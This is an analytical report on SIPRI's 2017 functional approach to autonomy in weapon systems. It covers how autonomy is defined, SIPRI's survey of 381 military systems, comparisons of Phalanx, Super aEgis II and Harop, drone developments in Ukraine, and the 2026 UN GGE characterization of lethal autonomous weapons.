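# SIPRI's functional approach to autonomy in weapon systems

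## What SIPRI set out to do and how it defined autonomy

The functional approach describes autonomy in weapons by assessing whether a weapon performs each task, such as steering, recognising a target or firing, without human input. It does not label the weapon as a whole. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used this approach to survey 381 military systems in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). SIPRI is an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments and disarmament since 1966.

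SIPRI wrote its report mainly for diplomats. Since 2013 states had been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. The first meeting on LAWS took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and its mandate was only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). More informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and SIPRI released its report in November 2017, the week the group first met.

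By then 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using LAWS, as did the Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Less than a year before, Boulanin's (2016) working paper *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems: A primer on autonomy* had listed nine such states. Most other states told CCW meetings that they were not ready to discuss a ban because they were still working out what growing autonomy would mean. Part of the difficulty was that delegates debating autonomous weapons could have different machines in mind. Boulanin noted that some states defined autonomy broadly enough to include weapons they already had, while others defined it so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified.

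SIPRI ran a one-year study to give delegates some common ground. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for it, though Boulanin and Verbruggen take sole responsibility for its views. They reviewed the technical and military literature, interviewed experts, and collected data on military research in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. They wanted delegates to understand how autonomy works, to have real examples of where it starts to cause legal or ethical concern, and to see which kinds of monitoring and regulation were realistic.

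### How a machine carries out a task on its own

SIPRI defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its computer programming with the environment. Boulanin and Verbruggen adapted the wording from Andrew Williams, an analyst at one of NATO's headquarters, who wrote a chapter on definitions in a 2015 NATO volume. Williams included programming to exclude animals, which fit many definitions of autonomy. The definition sets no threshold of intelligence and does not require the machine to learn, but a machine can be called autonomous only in relation to a particular task.

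To do a task alone, a machine must sense, decide and act. Sensing requires sensors and software that interprets their data. Software for detecting targets commonly compares incoming data with stored example patterns. It works by finding mathematical relationships, which is very different from human sight, so it can make errors a person would not make. In one experiment that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, researchers changed a picture of a lion in a way no human eye could detect, and the software labelled it a library.

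Next, a control system chooses the response. The simplest kind uses fixed if-then rules that tie each input to one action. The report's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. A purely mechanical mine runs no computer program, so the example stretches the definition a little, but the logic is the same. Such rules work only where the sensors can detect everything that matters, and weight alone does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Some rule-based systems also hold a model of their surroundings, as a robot vacuum cleaner may hold a map of the floor, but they still use fixed rules to choose an action for each situation.

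A deliberative control system plans its actions using a model of how the world works and responds to those actions, a value function that scores actions by how well they serve the goal, and rules for searching among possible plans. For a robot whose task is to pick up an object, the value function might give 1 for success, 0 for failure and perhaps 0.5 if the robot lifts the object and drops it. The report's military example is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for targets beyond visual range. Its goal is to attack a predetermined target. The control system uses sensor data and its model of the world to work out the quickest and most energy-efficient approach, then tracks the target until it has an opportunity to strike. Deliberative systems can handle situations their designers did not foresee, though they still do only what their programming allows. Some control systems also choose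 randomly between options. This can save a great deal of computation, but the same input may then produce different behaviour, which engineers rarely accept in weapons or other systems whose failure could kill.

A system acts through the wheels, wings or weapons that exert force on the world, and the motors and hydraulics that drive them. The whole chain may be in one machine or spread across several networked machines.

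Whether the mine or the missile ranks as more autonomous depends on the measure. The missile's decision-making is far more sophisticated than the mine's one crude rule. But humans leave more to the mine, because nobody picks its victim, whereas the missile's target is settled before homing begins.

### Three meanings of one word

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In his chapter of the NATO volume, he argues that people use "autonomy" to mean three different things, and Boulanin and Verbruggen adopt his three-way distinction.

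People often define autonomy by the human's role. If a machine stops and waits for human input, the human is "in the loop", and the machine is usually called semi-autonomous. If it proceeds by itself while a human watches and can step in, the human is "on the loop". If it proceeds and no human can intervene, the human is "out of the loop", and many writers call the machine fully autonomous. Some machines switch between these modes as the mission, the surroundings or the rules require.

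Engineers are more likely to use "autonomy" to mean how sophisticated a machine's decisions are. They call a machine automatic if it gives a simple mechanical response, as a toaster or a trip wire does, and automated if it follows more complex rules, as a programmable thermostat does. Experts disagree about what more a machine must do to count as autonomous. Some see only a difference of degree, while others, including the British Ministry of Defence, draw a sharper line. In the ministry's wording, which Williams reproduces, anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, whereas an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses between courses of action. Boulanin and Verbruggen grant that the distinction is useful on paper but report that it has proved difficult in practice to measure which category a given machine belongs to.

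The remaining question is which function the machine performs by itself. Scharre told CCW delegates in April 2015 that this was the most important of the three. His talk, published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), compares a toaster with a mine. Both are simple automatic devices that operate with no human in the loop once someone has switched them on. They differ only in their tasks, but that difference is enormous. Scharre's other example is the self-driving car, which stops, goes and changes lanes by itself and may choose the route, while a person presumably still chooses the destination.

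### Why SIPRI judged by function

Boulanin and Verbruggen agreed with Scharre on this point, and they state that judging autonomy by function is compatible with the other two approaches. The analysis still considers the human's role and the machine's sophistication, by asking of each function who, if anyone, can approve or stop it and how much the machine must work out for itself to perform it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen call talk of autonomy as a general attribute of systems "imprecise, if not meaningless", because a single label for a whole weapon hides differences among the many tasks it performs. Humans may control some of these tasks and not others, and an operator's power to direct or cancel a function can change during a mission, for instance when a radio link fails. Some tasks also need more self-governance than others. Navigation is comparatively easy to program for an aircraft in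 open sky, which meets few obstacles and obeys well-understood physics, but identifying a target in clutter is harder. The risks differ too, since autonomous navigation may present no significant ethical, legal or strategic risk, whereas autonomous targeting raises much greater concern.

The argument better supports calling a label for a whole weapon "imprecise" than calling it "meaningless". If control and sophistication differ from one function to the next, such a label must lose information, but it is meaningless only when the speaker does not name the function. In his talk to the delegates, Scharre used "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets on its own. The phrase labels a whole weapon, but its meaning is clear because it refers to one task. The functional approach therefore allows a category of autonomous weapons, provided that whoever proposes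 it says which function puts a weapon in that category.

The functional approach let SIPRI study autonomy wherever it occurs in military systems, including in the many weapons that no existing definition would class as autonomous.

### Separate readings instead of a ladder

People often describe autonomy as a spectrum from remote control to full autonomy. The numbered levels familiar from self-driving cars divide such a spectrum into steps. Each system gets one number, and a higher number means more autonomy. Williams's chapter reviews several military and aerospace versions. The most influential, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The numbers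 only rank the levels; as Williams points out, level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3.

The functional approach treats autonomy as a matter of degree within each task, where a human may have more or less control and the machine may be more or less sophisticated, but it does not add these up into a total for the whole system. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, describes autonomy as three spectrums, although the third, the type of task, is a spectrum only in a loose sense, since navigation and targeting are different jobs, not different amounts of one thing. It is more accurate to picture a table with a row for each function, a column each for the human's role and the machine's sophistication, and entries that may change during a mission. There is then often no answer to which of two weapons is more autonomous, for example when one flies its own route but waits for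 permission to fire and the other stays where soldiers put it but fires by itself.

Some designers of autonomy scales had already moved partway toward a functional approach. A team working for NASA's Johnson Space Center rated each function separately on four stages (observe, orient, decide and act), with eight levels per stage. That makes 4,096 possible profiles, and Williams objects that nobody knows what to do when the levels differ between stages. This objection matters much more to an engineer who needs one overall grade than to a diplomat who wants to know whether a human approves the shot.

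By then, the US military's own advisers had argued more bluntly against ladders of autonomy. The Defense Science Board task force report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) reviewed many of the studies on levels of autonomy that the Defense Department had funded and recommended that the department abandon the concept. The task force argued that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at the same time, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A system can therefore be at more than one level at once, whereas the concept suggests that a vehicle operates at one level for an entire mission. Sheridan had offered his levels as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between human and machine at a given moment, but military planners had turned them into a development roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the last.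 In the task force's view, this drew attention away from the people working with the computer and led to brittle designs, extra staff to fill the gaps, and fear among commanders of machines without limits.

Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the task force in support, and the two reports make the same point about simultaneous levels, but their purposes differ. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to buy and use more autonomy, and tried to reassure commanders that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous ...", meaning that humans supervise every system to some degree. That may well be true, but a lawyer or diplomat cannot tell from it whether anyone could have stopped a particular attack. The task force also accepted that autonomy comes in degrees. It described a continuum from complete human control of all decisions to the delegation of many functions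 under high-level supervision, and objected to dividing it into fixed levels for whole vehicles.

### Earlier statements of the functional view

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brought this way of thinking to the arms control debate before SIPRI did. In March 2014, before the first CCW meeting on LAWS, it gathered experts in law, ethics, artificial intelligence and military strategy. The resulting paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), describes autonomy as a characteristic "attached to a function or functions, not an object in itself". The paper argues that a single spectrum of autonomy becomes less useful the further one moves from remote control, because it leaves open the question "Autonomous in relation to what function?" UNIDIR advised states to identify the functions that worried them most and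 leave definitions for later, since an early definition based on technical features would be easy to circumvent.

UNIDIR also treated function as only one of seven variables that affect whether a system is acceptable. Others include how predictable the system's actions are, how precise its sensors are and what limits are placed on where it operates. A highly autonomous system that hunts sea mines in empty water might trouble few people, but a highly autonomous weapon for use in a crowded city would trouble many more.

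Kuptel and Williams (2014) made the same point in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, policy guidance for defence officials from a NATO-led multinational project. They wrote that machines are autonomous only with respect to certain functions, such as navigation and fuel management. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that autonomy is a greater worry in some functions than in others, citing the statement Kerstin Vignard made on UNIDIR's behalf at a CCW expert meeting in April 2016.

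SIPRI first used the approach in its December 2016 primer. Boulanin wrote the key passage there, including the words "imprecise, if not meaningless", and the 2017 report repeats it almost unchanged. The primer sorted autonomous functions into five areas: mobility, health management (a machine's care of its own power supply and faults), interoperability with other machines and with people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. The 2017 report kept all five as its capability areas but renamed the last one "targeting". Boulanin saw a growing consensus among CCW delegates and experts that the real concern was about battlefield intelligence and the use of force.

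## What SIPRI found when it catalogued weapons by function

By April 2017 SIPRI had catalogued 381 military systems that could perform at least one function autonomously. Of these, 175 carried weapons and 195 did not. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell whether the other 11 did. The catalogue included 221 air systems, 90 ground systems, 68 sea systems and 2 that worked in more than one domain. Developers had finished 225 of the systems, were still working on 131 and had cancelled 11.

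The search covered weapons and unarmed military robots in service or under development in 12 countries: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. SIPRI chose these countries because they were among the largest arms producers. It included unarmed robots partly because an army could later put weapons on them. It left out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. SIPRI states that the dataset is not comprehensive. Because the dataset includes only systems with an autonomous function, it also can't be used to estimate what share of the world's weapons have one.

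All the information came from open sources, including industry guides, company websites, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system but struggled to do so for many, and they graded the reliability of the information they had. Arms companies may exaggerate what their products can do, and armed forces may conceal how they use them, so the dataset is a better guide to the capabilities companies advertise than to how the weapons are used.

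### The five capability areas

Mobility is the largest functional area. SIPRI found that 277 of the 336 systems able to move could direct some of their own movement. Most followed a series of coordinates that an operator had entered. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, instead plans its own route, though a person still sets its speed, altitude and objective. Most ground vehicles could navigate alone only in areas mapped in advance.

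At least 154 systems used autonomy for targeting, which covers every step from detecting a target to attacking it. Britain's Rapier air defence system, for example, can launch a missile six seconds after detecting an aircraft.

Another 56 entries concern intelligence, meaning the collection and processing of information that may not relate directly to a target. The ScanEagle, a small Boeing drone, can find objects on the sea's surface, but its sensor can only tell water from non-water. Interoperability accounts for 55 entries. In a US Navy exercise in 2016, 13 unmanned boats together identified, surrounded and harassed a vessel while one person supervised them. Health management comes last with 42 systems, such as the SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot and detects engine failure or the loss of its data link. The true number is probably higher, because brochures and newspapers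 rarely mention such functions.

The counts add up to more than 381 because one system can appear in several areas. They also combine armed and unarmed systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that mobility is by far the most common autonomous function in weapon systems, but among the armed systems they counted, 130 have autonomous targeting and only 83 have autonomous mobility. Mobility leads overall because 184 unarmed robots steer themselves. Many of the armed systems are guns and launchers that do not move by themselves, and SIPRI did not count the flight of the missiles that air defence systems fire as mobility.

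### How a weapon recognises a target

Weapons find targets by themselves with automated target recognition (ATR), software that has worked on the same principle since the 1970s. Engineers store a library of target signatures in the system, and the software compares whatever a sensor detects with that library. It usually recognizes tanks by their shape and height, submarines by their sound, and missiles by their speed or radio emissions. If several objects match, the software ranks them by fixed rules. It cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in the field.

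Automatic target recognition (ATR) works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections increase sharply in worse weather or cluttered scenes. In 2017 only sentry guns used ATR to detect people, and they could recognise that a target was human but not whether the person was a soldier or a civilian. One retired South Korean model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. No existing system could check whether civilians were near its target.

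Boulanin and Verbruggen give two reasons for the slow progress. First, developers need large collections of images or other sensor data that show each target in many settings and weather conditions. Such data were scarce for many targets, above all people, and armed forces often classified what they had. Second, machine learning could help software tell a tank from a school bus, but engineers could not easily understand what the software had learned or predict how it would respond to unfamiliar input. The use of machine learning in ATR had therefore not gone beyond experiments.

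### Who decides to fire

Among the 154 systems with targeting functions, 50 use ATR only to advise an operator. The software may detect, track and even select a target, but a person decides whether to attack. Another 49 can attack without direct human involvement. Most of these protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and a person normally supervises them. Another 31, mostly air defence systems, advise an operator, but the researchers could not establish whether they could also attack by themselves. The remaining 24 only gather information about targets. Of these, 23 are unarmed, and it is unclear whether the other one is armed.

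Between 49 and 80 of the 130 armed systems with targeting functions, or 38 to 62 per cent, could attack unaided. The range is wide because it is unclear whether 31 of them can. The report's footnote about missing evidence on automatic firing is attached to the figure of 49, where it would contradict the text. It makes sense only for the 31 unclear systems, so it is probably misplaced.

### Three weapons compared

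The Phalanx is an American gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It fires only if its control system determines that an object is coming closer, has a predicted path that would hit the ship, and is moving within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust.

The Super aEgis II is a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DODAAM, which has reportedly sold it to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to guard air bases and other sites. It can supposedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. DODAAM originally designed it to do everything from detection to shooting by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company introduced three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and then order the gun to fire. In the second, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real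 time. According to DODAAM, every customer uses the password mode.

Israel's Harop is a loitering weapon that can search for six hours. It is an upgrade of the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them with no human input after launch. The Harop can do the same, and also has a mode for targets such as armoured vehicles, in which an operator follows the search through its cameras. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this mode "human-in-the-loop", but they describe an operator who supervises and can abort, which in their own terms is "on the loop". Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

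| Function | Phalanx | Super aEgis II | Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | None; the gun stays on its ship | None in the fixed version | Flies to an area set before launch and searches there |
| Detecting | Radar | Daylight and thermal cameras | Radar-seeking sensor, or optical and infrared sensors |
| Recognising | Path and speed of an approaching object | Heat and movement of a person | Radar signals, or target types set in advance |
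| Choosing between targets | Usually the most immediate threat | No information | May follow rules set before launch |
| Firing | Automatic once the crew activates it | On command, automatic with a supervisor, or automatic without one | Automatic against radars; under an operator's supervision against other targets |
| Stopping an attack | Crew can abort | Depends on the mode | In supervised mode, operator can abort until a few seconds before impact |

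All three weapons can select and attack a target without human input, so all three would count as autonomous under a yes-or-no label. That would group a gun that shoots at missiles heading for its own ship with a gun that shoots at people. It would also hide that the Super aEgis II's customers reportedly never let it fire unaided, and that the human's role in a Harop attack depends on the target. SIPRI's five capability areas would not show much of this either, since all three weapons fall under targeting. The differences appear only when targeting is broken into steps, as the report does in describing each type of weapon.

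### Weapons that can attack unaided

SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and some countries still used the Soviet S-75 Dvina from 1957. The figure of 89 is ambiguous because the report describes these countries in three ways: as having automatic systems, as having "automatic" or "semi-automatic" systems, and as countries that have deployed or are developing systems that attack by themselves. A country whose operators must approve every launch might fit one description but not another.

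The dataset also includes 17 models of active protection system, which defend armoured vehicles by firing at incoming rockets and missiles. Seven were in use. All 17 complete the whole process by themselves, because no human could react in time. Even a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away.

Operators control most loitering weapons remotely. SIPRI identified only four operational models that could find, track and attack targets on their own: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. The United States, Britain and Germany had started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

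Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded from the catalogue that most weapons able to attack without human help were defensive, and that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to have this ability.

### How far the counts depend on judgement

That conclusion does not fit Boulanin and Verbruggen's own account of the Brimstone, a British missile. The operator gives it an area and a type of target, and it uses radar to search the area for armoured vehicles. It can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Several Brimstones fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. An operator can choose to guide the missile with a laser, but otherwise it acts alone after launch and has no mode that requires human approval. Britain already had it in service in 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge that it works much like a loitering weapon, but they left it out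 of the dataset because it is a guided munition. Loitering weapons are therefore the only offensive type only within the catalogue. SIPRI also excluded loitering weapons that could stay in the air for 30 minutes or less, such as the American Switchblade, which can fly for ten minutes.

A choice SIPRI made to keep the workload manageable affected one of the study's main findings. Delegates who relied on that finding could have concluded that offensive autonomy was confined to a few Israeli products.

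Deciding what counts as an autonomous function also took judgement. Boulanin and Verbruggen concede that ATR is technically closer to basic automation than to autonomy, and that systems which follow preset coordinates are arguably "not truly autonomous". Both meet SIPRI's definition, but a definition limited to sophisticated decision-making would give far lower totals for mobility and targeting. The counts measure how much people have handed over to machines and are poor evidence of how capable the machines are.

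The appendix lists three sentry guns "with autonomous engagement", but according to the main text, two of them, the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, only alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. If the 49 systems that can attack unaided include these two, the total is too high.

SIPRI's choice of countries is also dated. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), reports a growing presence of producers from Turkey and Eastern Europe, which SIPRI's list of 12 does not cover. Stop Killer Robots largely agrees with SIPRI about the older weapons, describing them as mostly defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operator. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) takes a worldwide sample of 24 loitering weapons. It covers more countries than SIPRI did but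 also relies on open sources, including manufacturers' brochures, so it shares the problem that advertised capabilities may be overstated.

### What has changed since 2017

SIPRI's findings on swarms and machine learning are out of date. In 2017, every system in the dataset that could operate in a swarm or other collective was still a demonstration or under development. The war in Ukraine has since brought some of this technology into use.

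The best-documented change is in mobility and interoperability. In 2017, most self-navigating systems other than missiles depended on GPS and could not cope with an enemy trying to disrupt them. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep a group of drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which makes them harder to jam. The operator switches between them on one screen and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

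Sources disagree about whether this counts as swarming. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. The Ukrainian article *Від весільного дрона до рою* ("From wedding drone to swarm", LB.ua, 2026) calls swarming the next step and stresses that a swarm depends on cooperation, not numbers. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. SIPRI's report helps clarify this by separating coordinated movement, the easiest form of cooperation, from attacks in which weapons divide targets among themselves. The Ukrainian cargo flights are coordinated movement.

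Machine vision has also become better at tracking targets. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. An operator looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, selected five patches of pixels on it and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres autonomously and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives. Each was locked on to its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones performed the tracking and steering functions, while the operator chose the target, divided it among them and ordered the attack. The article nonetheless presents the demonstration as proof that autonomous swarms are a reality.

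Recognition software is in use at the front too. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* ("Without GPS and constant communication", 2026) reports that AI helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming. The shortage of training data that held ATR back has eased. Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war. This footage should help most with the vehicles, landscapes and weather of Ukraine, and less with a war elsewhere. More footage also does not make it easier to predict how trained software will respond to something new.

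Evidence that machines now decide to fire is thinner. Martyshchenko's article on the Ukrainian forces' use of AI is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"). The quotation beneath the headline describes only software that spots a target a kilometre away, possibly before the drone's pilot has seen it, and guides the drone towards it. A person can still approve the attack when software handles detection and guidance in this way. Kakissis (2026) reported in October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

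## Defining autonomous weapons in the UN talks

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their study with eight recommendations for the new GGE. The first was to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of treating LAWS as a general category. They argued that the category kept states arguing over how autonomous a weapon had to be to qualify, although the legal and ethical worries were about particular tasks. They expected delegates to agree more easily if they talked about functions.

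Autonomous weapons are also an awkward category because designers can build autonomy into any kind of weapon, whereas people usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose (Conn, 2025). A rule on autonomous weapons cannot name a recognisable kind of device, the way the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers does, so its scope depends entirely on how it defines them.

States kept the category anyway, but in October 2025 they still disagreed about what it covered, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025). On 4 September 2026, the GGE agreed on a working description, which it calls a characterization.

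### Human role, machine capability or task

Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted the definitions in use in 2017 into three groups. The first concerns the human's role. For example, a 2012 US Defense Department directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

The second family of definitions concerns what the machine can do. British military doctrine of 2017 kept the Ministry of Defence's demanding test, under which an autonomous system must understand its commanders' intent. Humans may still supervise such a system.

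The third approach focuses on the task, especially tasks regulated by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. In 2015, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning that they select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers intercepting, damaging or destroying it. Switzerland's broader working definition, from 2016, covered weapons able to carry out tasks governed by IHL "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". Because it includes partial replacement, this definition could cover a weapon whose software identifies targets while a person approves every shot.

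Boulanin and Verbruggen's sorting of the definitions, which they admit is "hardly ideal", hides how similar the American and Red Cross definitions are. Both cover the same two functions and require that no human intervenes in them. The British definition differs from both because it depends on the quality of the machine's reasoning.

The American definition has changed little. The Defense Department reissued its directive in January 2023, and the international lawyer Aurel Sari cites that version in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026). It uses the term "operator", which it defines as a person. Britain no longer has an official definition. A House of Lords committee urged the government in December 2023 to adopt one, and the government declined the following year. At the GGE's last session, the British delegate referred to the "manner of functioning" of these systems, according to the United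 Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has kept its approach. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called the group's draft characterization "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it.

### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

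The characterization grew out of the "rolling text", a series of drafts that the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated from 2024. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it can also be used without killing anyone. The draft allows the wording to be changed later and certain types of system to be excluded.

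Paragraph 25 of the final report, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), keeps the three verbs but changes much of the wording around them. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", which must be able to perform all three functions "in a way that results in loss of life" without its operator intervening.

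The phrase about loss of life came late. On 31 August, South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the main sentence, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama objected that IHL also protects civilians from injury and civilian property from damage, and Ireland and New Zealand feared upsetting a compromise. Before the group adopted the report, the Chair put on record that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon able to kill therefore counts even if a particular strike only destroys an empty vehicle. An interceptor that can only catch drones in a net would presumably not count.

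Delegates also argued over targets that people choose in advance. A supplementary paragraph, 25A, says that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It makes an exception for a specific target or "specific group of targets". Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan considered this a loophole. Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates, and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because the other word order might let a machine pick individual targets from a broad category.

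The Chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" but explained it narrowly. The people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must themselves have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular military formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still falls within the characterization. This addresses Bangladesh's concern better than Ireland's, because it specifies who must determine the group but not how long that decision remains valid.

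Sari is mainly concerned about the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Sari argues that the older wording covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon's operation. It would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can fire without that data. The new phrase may include looser arrangements, such as a network in which one sensor finds a target, software elsewhere checks it and whichever weapon is best placed attacks. The components could change from one strike to the next, so it might not be possible to say in advance what made up the autonomous weapon. States might then have to legally review sensors and software that are not weapons themselves. The Chair maintained that both phrases mean the same thing.

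Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It said the characterization was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. It also said that the report's references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and that the text should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. States therefore agreed on paragraph 25 as a working description, not as a treaty definition.

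### Four weapons under four definitions

The differences become clearer when the definitions are applied to actual weapons. Phalanx is a ship-defence gun, Harpy is a loitering weapon that seeks out radars, and Brimstone is a missile that can search an area for armoured vehicles. The landmine here is a simple one that explodes under a person's weight.

| Weapon | United States | United Kingdom (2017) | Red Cross | GGE, paragraph 25 |
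|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, even under supervision | No | Yes | Probably, because its fire could kill |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brimstone searching an area | Doubtful; depends on what the operator selected | No | Yes | Doubtful; the exception for a specific group may apply |
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Excluded; the directive does not apply to mines | No | Doubtful; it detects weight but hardly selects | Doubtful, probably no; it does not identify a target |

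None of the four weapons is autonomous under the British definition, because none of them understands what its commander wants. A government using that definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons and keep all four. The Red Cross definition includes at least three of them, but the Red Cross does not necessarily want all three banned.

Phalanx probably counts as an autonomous weapon under a test based on capability. The Chair stated that the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. Phalanx is designed to stop missiles, which carry no crew, but it fires at an object because of its path and speed, and a piloted aircraft could meet those conditions.

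Whether Brimstone counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on what the operator knows before launch. The American directive has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which includes missiles that find their target after launch if the attackers' tactics make it likely that the missile will encounter only targets an operator has selected. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States likewise distinguished strikes on a specific target or target group from those in which the operator "has not expressly intended" to strike one. Brimstones fired at a column of tanks that the crew has already found would probably be semi-autonomous. The same missiles sent to look for any tanks in an area would come much closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

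Paragraph 25 has a similar difficulty with Brimstone, made worse by its reliance on capability. The missile can search for targets nobody has picked out, so on capability alone it should always count as a LAWS. The exception, however, depends on what people determined before a particular attack. If the exception applies attack by attack, the same missile is a LAWS in some attacks and not in others. If it covers only weapons that can never choose among targets, it adds almost nothing to the main sentence. The Chair asked states to read the two sentences of 25A consistently, but did not say which of these results they should accept.

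Whether a landmine qualifies is doubtful for a different reason. It reacts to weight, whatever its source, so it hardly "identifies" anything. The definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may still include it, because "selecting" there can mean merely detecting a target. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed a rule against LAWS triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Convention. The group's December draft left open whether to exclude certain types of system but did not name mines.

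### A category bounded by functions

The GGE still discusses LAWS as a category, contrary to SIPRI's first recommendation, but it settled the category's boundary in a way that fits SIPRI's reasoning. Paragraph 25 sets no minimum level of intelligence and does not require a weapon to be "fully" autonomous. A stationary gun can therefore count as LAWS, while a weapon that navigates by itself does not if a person chooses each target.

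This resemblance is not evidence that SIPRI influenced the text, because the United States and the Red Cross had both defined autonomous weapons by the functions of selecting and attacking targets before the SIPRI report appeared. The group's own papers also use the Red Cross's term. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper by the Chair on the "critical functions" of LAWS.

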